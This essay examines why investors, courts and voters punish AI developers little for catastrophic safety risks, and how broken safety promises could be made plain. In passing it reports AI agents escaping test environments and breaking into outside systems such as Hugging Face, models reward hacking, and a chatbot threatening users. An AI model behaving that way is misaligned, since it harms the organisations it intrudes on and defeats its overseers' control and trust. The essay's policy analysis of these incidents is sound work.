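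Financial fraud, by contrast, brings a large reputational penalty. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) estimated it at more than seven times the legal penalty across 585 companies that American regulators had pursued. They took the fall in market value and subtracted legal penalties and the part of the fall that corrected a price inflated by false accounts. For every dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar plus about $3.08, of which $2.71 was due to lost reputation.

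The evidence on product recalls is more mixed. In 1985, Jarrell and Peltzman found that shareholders of drug companies and carmakers lost considerably more than the direct cost of a recall. Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly corrected some of the car data and found little sign of an extra loss for carmakers.

These results suggest that investors add a reputational penalty mainly when the injured party does business with the company. A lender who has seen false accounts charges more for the next loan, and a patient who has heard about a contaminated drug buys another brand. Both reactions reduce future profits. Someone who lives downwind of a refinery may hate it, but usually isn't a customer and can only penalize the company through a court or a regulator.

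Plane crashes are an exception. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna cite a study of 67 crashes of American airliners between 1960 and 1985, in which airlines lost only $38,000 of market value for each death or serious injury, even though the victims were paying customers. However, insurers paid most of the claims, and other travellers may have seen a crash as a freak event with little bearing on their own next flight. Harm to a customer probably costs a company much only if it makes other customers expect the same treatment. Alphabet's fall in February 2024 fits this version of the rule, since analysts feared that Gemini's pictures would make users distrust Google's other AI products.

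### What a dangerous saving is worth to shareholders

Suppose that a company worth $50 billion stops some of its maintenance and saves $100 million a year. The change adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster that would do $200 billion of damage. (All these figures are invented.) The expected harm to everyone is twice the saving:

1/1,000 × $200 billion = $200 million a year

But shareholders have limited liability, which means that they can lose the value of their shares and no more. Their expected loss is only half the saving:

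1/1,000 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

The shareholders are $50 million a year better off, and the public bears the rest of the risk. If investors value the company at 15 times its yearly profit and don't know it has neglected maintenance, the $100 million yearly saving adds $1.5 billion to its market value. If they know about the neglect and its risks, they count only the $50 million net gain, which still adds $750 million. Better information would therefore halve the reward for neglect, but it wouldn't make investors punish it.

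Shareholders in this company would object only if the added risk were above 1 in 500 a year, the point at which their expected loss equals the saving. Society's expected loss exceeds the saving once the added risk is above 1 in 2,000 a year.

In practice investors know far less than this. The saving appears in the next quarterly accounts, but the added risk isn't reported anywhere. The chance of avoiding the extra disaster for ten years is 0.999^10, or 99%. A manager could save $1 billion over that decade, collect the bonuses and retire with an excellent record. Ten years without a disaster would not help investors tell this company from a careful one.

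Limited liability mattered little for BP, which was rich enough to pay more than $60 billion and survive. It mattered far more for Union Carbide, whose plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people in 1984. The company's value fell 27% in the first month, from $3.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna later estimated a cost of $164 million per casualty. At that rate, 3,000 deaths would have cost nearly $500 billion, but shareholders had only $3.5 billion to lose. The comparison is crude, because Indian victims could expect much lower compensation than American ones, but a catastrophe on that scale would cost far more than most companies' shares are worth.

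Voters behave in a similar way, even though they have no shares to protect. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared county-level results in American presidential elections with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. People know who sent them a relief cheque, but few could name the official who strengthened a flood wall. We can't tell from the election results whether voters were indifferent to prevention or had never heard of it.

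### When investors react before an accident

Investors sometimes respond to bad news about safety even without an accident. In 1989 the American government first published its Toxic Release Inventory, which lists how much of each toxic chemical companies release. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna report that the companies' shares lost an average of 1.2% over the next six days, almost as much as after an explosion. In India, shares fell when an environmental group gave companies lower ratings than investors had expected, according to *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility*.

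Both disclosures gave investors a figure or a grade that they could compare across companies, whereas the Baker panel published a 374-page report. However, both disclosures concerned pollution that was already happening and that a company might soon have to pay for, so they are weaker evidence that investors would react to a small chance of a disaster.

An accident at one company can also make investors reconsider its competitors. Heflin and Wallace, in *The BP Oil Spill*, found that after Deepwater Horizon the shares of other companies drilling in American waters fell, while the oil industry as a whole showed no reaction. The other companies' wells had not become more dangerous, so investors had either underestimated the risk before or expected expensive new rules for everyone. They also cite research showing that after the Bhopal gas leak, chemical companies that had disclosed more about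 their environmental record lost less than the rest. Those disclosures were available before the leak, but investors seem not to have used them fully until after it.

### How far AI developers resemble oil companies

Neglect is at least as hard for outsiders to see at an AI developer as at a refinery. OpenAI recorded strange behaviour by its agents in May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, but investors could not read those records, just as they could not read BP's audits. A developer also benefits from neglect immediately, because skipping a test lets it release its model sooner.

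Only catastrophic accidents are rare. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, which gives investors much more information than they had about Texas City. The refinery also had smaller warnings. The same vent had released flammable vapour at least eight times before the accident, and BP investigated only three of those releases. But small incidents can be misleading, as BP's injury rate was. A developer could reduce the number of agents that get into other people's computers and still not know whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon.

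Limited liability applies unusually to AI because the largest developers are so valuable. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so on paper its shareholders could bear even the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI counts as severe harm. But that value rests mostly on expected future profits, and much of it would probably disappear if such harm destroyed the public's trust, just when victims needed compensation.

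Funds that hold shares across the whole economy have more reason to worry than the owners of a single developer. In the invented example, the developer's shareholders avoid $150 billion of the damage, but some of that would fall on other businesses that a broad fund also owns. The fund would therefore lose money if the developer skimped on safety, even if doing so looked profitable for the developer. But the fund would still have to discover the danger, and it might own only a few per cent of the developer.

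Under the harmed-customer rule, investors have little reason to mark down a developer for loosening a safety threshold, because the added danger falls mostly on bystanders and customers get the same useful product, perhaps earlier. Investors can at least estimate a polluter's legal costs, but AI companies have faced hardly any for breaking voluntary promises. If AI companies follow the pattern that Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found, shareholders will start to care about a missing system card when a regulator can fine the company for it, and the company's market value will fall by roughly the amount of the fine.

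## Whether pressure over visible harm draws effort away from catastrophic risk

If customers, courts and investors mostly punish harm to people who can complain about it, a developer has good reason to spend its safety budget on preventing such harm. That could leave too little for dangers such as AI-designed viruses. Critics who care most about present harms such as bias have the opposite complaint, that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from those harms.

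### A fixed pool or shared work

According to the diversion claim, a developer has a fixed pool of safety staff, computing power and executive attention, and allocates it in response to the most recent scandal. An engineer who is improving a chatbot's replies to suicidal teenagers can't use that time to test whether the chatbot helps people make weapons.

Even experts' attention may follow the news. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but twentieth by severity. The gap may reflect the risk's visibility, or it may arise because only experts on a given risk rated its severity.

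The opposing claim is that work on visible harm also prepares a developer for severe risks. This work produces filters, teams that have handled an emergency, and a habit of delaying a launch after a bad test result. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that present harms can make existential risks worse.

A simple formula shows where the two claims disagree. Suppose a scandal moves E engineers onto visible harm. A share d of them come from work on severe risks, and a share s of their new work also protects against severe risks. Measured in engineers, severe-risk work changes by:

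E × (s − d)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 engineers move to work on visible harms and 20% of their new work carries over to severe risk. If 30 of them came from severe-risk work, that work loses the equivalent of 10 engineers. If only 10 did, it gains the equivalent of 10. The net effect therefore depends on where the engineers come from and how much of their work carries over.

### What developers publish

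Published research shows little sign that scandals shifted developers' research towards visible harms. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers published by five large companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. None covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, although the first lawsuit over a suicide linked to a chatbot was filed five months before the period ended.

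Five months is a short time to finish a study, and a company facing such a lawsuit has good reason not to publish what it learns. The counts are therefore better evidence of what companies wanted to discuss than of what their staff were doing.

Pressure over visible harm may have had more influence on the choice between kinds of severe-risk research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse. The largest group, 39%, was about making better use of human feedback in training, which also makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users. Only 4% were about models that might seek power. Delaney and colleagues expected that work to do less for a company's reputation because most of the danger lies in the future.

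This pattern fits the diversion claim, but companies would want to study human feedback even without a scandal, because it also makes models more useful. Another 24% of the papers were about interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Few customers would notice progress in interpretability.

System cards also show no shift away from catastrophic risk. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the system cards and technical reports of seven model families from 2022 to 2025 for keywords on twelve topics. Weapons and cybersecurity received more attention towards the end of the period, while developers "distinctly underplayed" mental health and addiction. The researchers suggest this is partly because psychological harm is less tangible than a violent picture. A tester can judge a picture at once, but may need to follow a user through many conversations to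 notice dependence. A testing team may therefore struggle to find the cause of a death that newspapers report widely.

The search covers only the first few months after the best-known chatbot lawsuit. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard tests, and it still tests for dangerous hacking ability. Outsiders can see that the list of tests grew, but not whether the people who wrote the new test had to drop other work.

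OpenAI did not give its long-term safety team the computing power it had promised. One of the team's leaders blamed the company's focus on products, not work on present harms, so this case does not support the claim that such work draws effort away from catastrophic risk either. Both kinds of safety work compete for resources with product development, which brings in the money.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

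In 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as a response to break-ins by Claude models, which the company disclosed in July. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the security push to early April, nearly four months before that disclosure.

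Anthropic had concluded that its new Mythos model would attract well-resourced attackers and that its monitoring had not kept up with its own use of AI agents. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. By Anthropic's account, most of the people who moved came from products and model training, so d in the formula was probably close to zero.

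Anthropic had strengthened its monitoring of agents at work inside the company, but the break-ins happened during test runs, and it generally checked only a sample of those after they had finished. In the incidents it disclosed in July, the models were in an outside company's test environment where internet access had been left open by mistake.

Those incidents did draw effort towards a severe risk, agents acting beyond their developer's control. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also built a classifier to detect and block a model's attempts to escape its test environment.

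This is a favourable case for the opposing claim because the accident was a small version of the feared catastrophe. A suicide after months of conversation doesn't resemble a biological attack in that way, so the chatbot lawsuits may do much less to prepare a developer for such an attack.

### What a content filter contributes to weapons safeguards

An output classifier is a second model that reads a chatbot's answer, scores how likely the answer is to break a rule, and blocks it if the score is too high. Developers can use the same design against sexual content, insults and instructions for making weapons, but only some parts can be reused from one to another.

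| Part of the system | From offensive content to weapons |
|---|---|
| Software that scores an answer before the user sees it | Carries over almost entirely |
| Staff who review blocked answers and suspend accounts | Carries over, but the reviewers need scientific training |
| Examples for training the classifier | Hardly carry over, because offensive text is plentiful, while weapons instructions are rare, dangerous to write and need an expert to label them |
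| Judging one answer at a time | Works less well, because a user can split a weapons project into innocent-looking questions |
| Acceptable error rate | Does not carry over |

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of the answers it should block. For insults that is a good result, because users see 95% fewer of them. Someone who wants to make a weapon may need only one complete answer. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is:

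1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

If the developer suspends the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to:

1 − 0.95^3 = 14%

The parts that carry over include account suspension, an ordinary moderation tool, so they can make up for some of the parts that don't. They can't make up for all of them, because a user might open another account or find a trick that defeats the classifier every time.

Moving a classifier to a new task can also create a new problem. When Anthropic adapted its escape classifier for use during training, it had to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection. A filter on a finished product doesn't create that incentive, because the model is no longer learning from what gets blocked.

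Research on robustness, which aims to make models behave well in unusual situations, also applies to both visible harm and catastrophic risk. Delaney and colleagues point out that it could have prevented Microsoft's Bing chatbot from threatening users and could make information about biological weapons harder to extract. It is difficult for outsiders to judge how much work on one problem helps with the other in practice. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection.

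### The critics of catastrophe talk

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs and then rejects the argument that warnings about extinction distract from AI's current harms. Critics say these warnings make AI sound immensely powerful, which attracts investment, and give technology executives a leading role in policy debates, where they argue for regulating themselves. In the critics' account, companies can talk about future models instead of the faults of current ones. Politicians also write laws for the future, while biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy continue.

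Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, add that whoever defines catastrophe also decides whose suffering counts. If extinction outweighs everything else, racism can never come first, because it harms only part of humanity. Most safety frameworks apply this ranking by setting thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's cover it. The frameworks influence which tests developers build, and those tests influence which research gets funded and published.

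To test this, they used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in their title or abstract and none named Black communities. Some researchers had found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English, but they presented this as a problem of ethics, not safety.

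These counts are better evidence of neglect than of diversion. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same years, but their share stayed roughly steady because the conferences nearly tripled in size. At the technical conferences alone, the share fell to 4.2% by 2025. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions place most work on social bias under ethics, which accounts for some of the separation.

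It is awkward for both sides that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming models or ways to control them. Most of the others were about interpretability, attacks on models or training methods, so catastrophic risk had not taken over safety research either.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT's success explains the investment better than fear of extinction does, and that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries. They also argue that politicians can deal with both kinds of risk. California's later laws on companion chatbots and frontier AI, which took effect on the same day in January 2026, are a good example. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the group is not neutral. They accept that some choices involve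 a trade-off, since removing biased text from training data, for instance, might do nothing about extinction.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim on the public in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then judged which outcomes AI could cause, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

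The table gives the average difference between people who read the existential headlines and the control group. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
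| Present harms are likely (1–10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1–10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 predictions in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance alone. The fall of 0.42 in May, the only result here that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. People in every group still thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

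The experiments tested whether stories about catastrophe reduce concern about present harms, which is the reverse of the diversion claim. One group read only headlines about present harms, so researchers could use the published data to check whether those headlines made people worry less about catastrophe.

Even that would show only what individuals think after reading a few headlines. A person can become more worried about several risks at once, but a developer can't assign the same engineer full-time to two projects.

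### The records that would settle it

A developer could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many people and how much computing power it assigns to each kind of risk every month, and where transferred staff came from. Researchers could then compare a developer that had a scandal with one that didn't. Suppose the share of safety staff working on severe risks falls from 40% to 34% at the first company and from 40% to 38% at the second. The estimated effect of the scandal is:

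(34 − 40) − (38 − 40) = −4 percentage points

The researchers would need the number of staff as well as the shares. If the first company's safety staff grew from 200 to 300 in the same period, the number working on severe risks would have risen from 80 to 102, even though their share fell.

No leading developer appears to publish such records regularly. Anthropic's public roadmap lists safety goals but not how many people work on them. The company's figure of 150 engineers is unusually specific, but it describes one temporary move. OpenAI reported the share of its computing power used for alignment to the Australian inquiry, but that figure doesn't show whether the increase was taken from products or from other safety work.

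## Ways to make a broken safety promise plain to non-experts

In February 2026 The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had pointed out xAI's missed deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law on frontier AI. OpenAI replied that the group had misread its safety framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). A reader needed the framework, a system card and the statute to judge who was right.

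Legibility is how easily a non-expert can tell that a developer broke a promise, and which developer did it. Some proposals for improving it have experts read the documents for the public. Others reword promises, let outsiders inspect developers' records, or make promises legally binding.

### Grades and trackers

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition covers nine developers. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and surveyed the companies about matters they had not published. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

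| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Letter grades are easy to understand but hide the exact scores, which eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B−, which starts at 2.7, and OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+, which starts at 2.3.

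An overall grade is also a poor way to alert people to a broken promise. Anthropic had a C+ in December 2025, and it had a C+ again in July, even though in February it had dropped its pledge to pause. The written findings were more useful because they named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The news site Axios ran the story as *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a headline that summed up changes in four companies' long policy documents in words anyone could follow.

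NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, objected that the index does not suit developers of open models, which users can download and modify. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. Companies can also point out that the institute campaigns on AI risk and has called for a pause in development.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only how well companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33%, the two highest scores. The Midas Project's trackers come closer to identifying breaches, because one follows companies' progress on the Seoul commitments and another records changes to their published policies.

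A company can raise any of these grades by publishing a better document, and eWeek warns that the index does not certify how safely a model performs. The safety company Gray Swan tests the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's first results for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in content it was processing, so a single letter grade for Google would not have shown either result.

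Tests like these address the complaint about paperwork, but a bad result breaks a promise only if the developer had committed to a particular score.

### A promise with a trigger and a date

The February 2026 dispute shows how much wording matters. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

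OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. According to a longer version of Fortune's article, OpenAI said they were needed only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods. It had tried to clarify this in the system card released with the model. Even if that was an honest reading of the framework, a company invites suspicion when it explains a promise only as it releases the model.

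In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some experts questioned whether the company had properly put the same safeguards in place for models it was using on a large scale internally, Fortune (2026) reported. Nobody has shown that the safeguards would have stopped the agents.

In plain words, the original commitment is roughly that a model with High hacking ability must have safeguards against misalignment. A checkable version might read:

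> If we treat a model as High in cybersecurity, for any reason, we will publish an outside auditor's report on whether it can evade our monitoring. We will do this before anyone outside the company can use the model. If we release it without the report, we have broken this promise.

"Treat as" avoids an argument about whether the model has really reached the threshold, and "for any reason" rules out an unstated condition about working alone. The release sets the deadline, and anyone can check whether the report exists. If the company missed the deadline, a newspaper could print:

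> The company released its new AI model on Thursday without the outside safety check it had promised for any model this good at hacking.

An editor could print that without explaining capability thresholds. The company's only good answer would be to produce the report.

The new promise is narrower than the old one, because a model that cannot evade monitoring might still be dangerous in other ways. It also requires only a report, so a company could publish a damning one and release the model anyway. A stricter version would require the model to pass, but then the company and its critics could argue about what counts as passing. A developer could keep the broad aim and add the checkable promise to it.

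### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

Some promises are exact but impossible for outsiders to check, such as OpenAI's promise of computing power for its long-term safety team. An auditor with access to the company's records could have told the public within a year that the team was not getting what it was promised.

The US government has begun to require auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe three proposals in Congress, each of which would let the government block dangerous models:

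- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the company's own staff.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release and rely on independent organisations for the checks.
- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with support from both parties, but most of its measures would not begin until 18 months after it became law.

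An auditor usually examines records after the event, while an evaluator working inside the company could notice a skipped test before the model's release. Zvi writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to "at least some form of embedded evaluators". His caution is sensible, because embedded evaluators will do little for the public if they need the company's permission to examine something or publish their findings.

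It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the researchers assigned auditors to randomly chosen plants, paid the auditors from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest.

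### Incident reports and notices to investors

Incident reporting can reveal that a safeguard failed even when nobody outside the company noticed. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides. They distinguish events that caused harm from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

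Wei and Heim found that a reporting system rarely serves both learning and punishment well. Staff are less willing to admit mistakes to an agency that might fine their employer, so systems meant for learning are often voluntary and may keep secret the names of people who report. This secrecy may improve safety, but it doesn't help non-experts see that a safety promise has been broken. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

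On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents that promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Two months later, California accused the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and notified the organisations affected. The public cannot tell who is right, because a promise of openness is hard to check without knowing what there was to disclose.

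Publicly traded companies could also tell investors when they break a safety promise. American companies must report certain important events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days, and Allmendinger and colleagues cite a proposal to use it for AI incidents. Anthropic's listing in November makes this more practical. But these reports cover only what matters to investors, so Allmendinger and colleagues argue for "double materiality", under which a company would also disclose risks to others that may never cost it anything.

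### When the law turns a promise into a duty

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of a law that makes a company's own promise binding. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. Because violating its own framework is illegal for a company, the state does not need to set the framework's thresholds.

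They must also publish a report by the time they release each new model. That rule would have made Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro much harder to defend, even though the law exempts releases that are mainly for evaluation.

| Law | What it makes checkable | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whether a framework and a report on each new model exist, and whether the company follows its framework | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
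| New York's RAISE Act | Whether a framework exists, and whether the state hears of a serious incident within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Mostly for the regulator: risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

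The American fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, or $1 million every 13 minutes. The maximum European fine is much more serious, but the companies send most of the evidence to the European Commission, so a newspaper reader would have to wait for the Commission to act.

SB 53 also has two gaps. First, a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law punishes a company for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing it. Second, the incidents developers must report to the state mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had to report it only if a model had deceived the company to escape its controls in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. The reports are also confidential, and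 the state publishes only anonymous summaries.

In August, OpenAI itself asked California to close part of the second gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect its lead over competitors. That is a reason to examine the proposal's details, but the change would cover the kind of accident that had just happened.

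No fine under SB 53 had been made public by early December 2026. California's November suit against OpenAI relies on older, more general laws, but part of it is about a broken assurance. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of telling the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

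### What disclosure changed in other fields

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. The policy became a standard example in arguments for simple public grades.

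The finding that the grade cards reduced hospital admissions has not held up. Using better data, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California just before the cards were introduced. Illness then also fell in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The cards may still have made restaurants improve what inspectors measured, but there is no longer good evidence that they made diners safer. Grades could likewise lead AI companies to improve what is measured without making users safer.

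The evidence from mining is more encouraging. After 2010, American mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission had to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared their mines with those of other owners. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while the mines became slightly less productive. The records were already on a government website, so the gain probably came from putting them where investors and managers would notice them. A missed safety deadline might likewise have more effect in Anthropic's annual report than on a campaigner's website.

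Publicity can also influence companies that it doesn't name. In 2009 the American workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose fines reached a cutoff, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared violations near workplaces fined just above the cutoff with violations near those fined just below it, which should otherwise have been similar. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections for the same improvement. These press releases resemble the one-sentence breach notice, except that a regulator had already established the violation.

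*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated an earlier audit that had named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ for products that often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women from photographs. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for those women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This wasn't an experiment, so the three companies might have improved anyway, but repeating the same test made any improvement easy to see.

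Grades can also do harm. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgeons in the early 1990s. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see risks the adjustment missed.

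An AI developer could protect its record in a similar way, by looking less hard for incidents or deciding that a model falls just below a threshold. Grades are more reliable when they rest on facts the developer cannot easily influence, such as the results of outside tests.

### Smaller promises and audiences that cannot act

A precise promise is easier to break visibly, so developers may respond by promising less. Suppose a promise is worth $40 million to a developer in trust and goodwill, there is a 20% chance that it will break the promise, and a breach costs it $300 million if people notice. (These figures are invented.) If people notice one breach in ten, the expected cost is:

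0.2 × 0.1 × $300 million = $6 million

The developer gains by making the promise. But if people notice every breach, the expected cost is $60 million, and the developer is better off saying nothing unless it can reduce the chance of a breach below about 13%. Making breaches plain would therefore mostly deter promises that developers were likely to break. The public loses little without those promises, and it learns which companies were never sure they could keep them. It does lose something if an ambitious promise would have made a company try harder. SB 53 limits how far large developers can avoid making promises by requiring them to have a framework, but it lets them choose how demanding the thresholds are.

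The more serious difficulty is that people may understand a breach but have no way to respond. A newspaper could have explained xAI's missed deadline in one sentence, but there is little sign that it hurt the company. Few of an AI developer's business customers can switch as easily as a diner who sees a bad hygiene grade and eats next door.

A large customer, such as a government department or a bank, could write a developer's promises and deadlines into its contract. If the developer then missed a deadline, for example by publishing a safety report late, the customer would have the right to withhold payment or leave without penalty.
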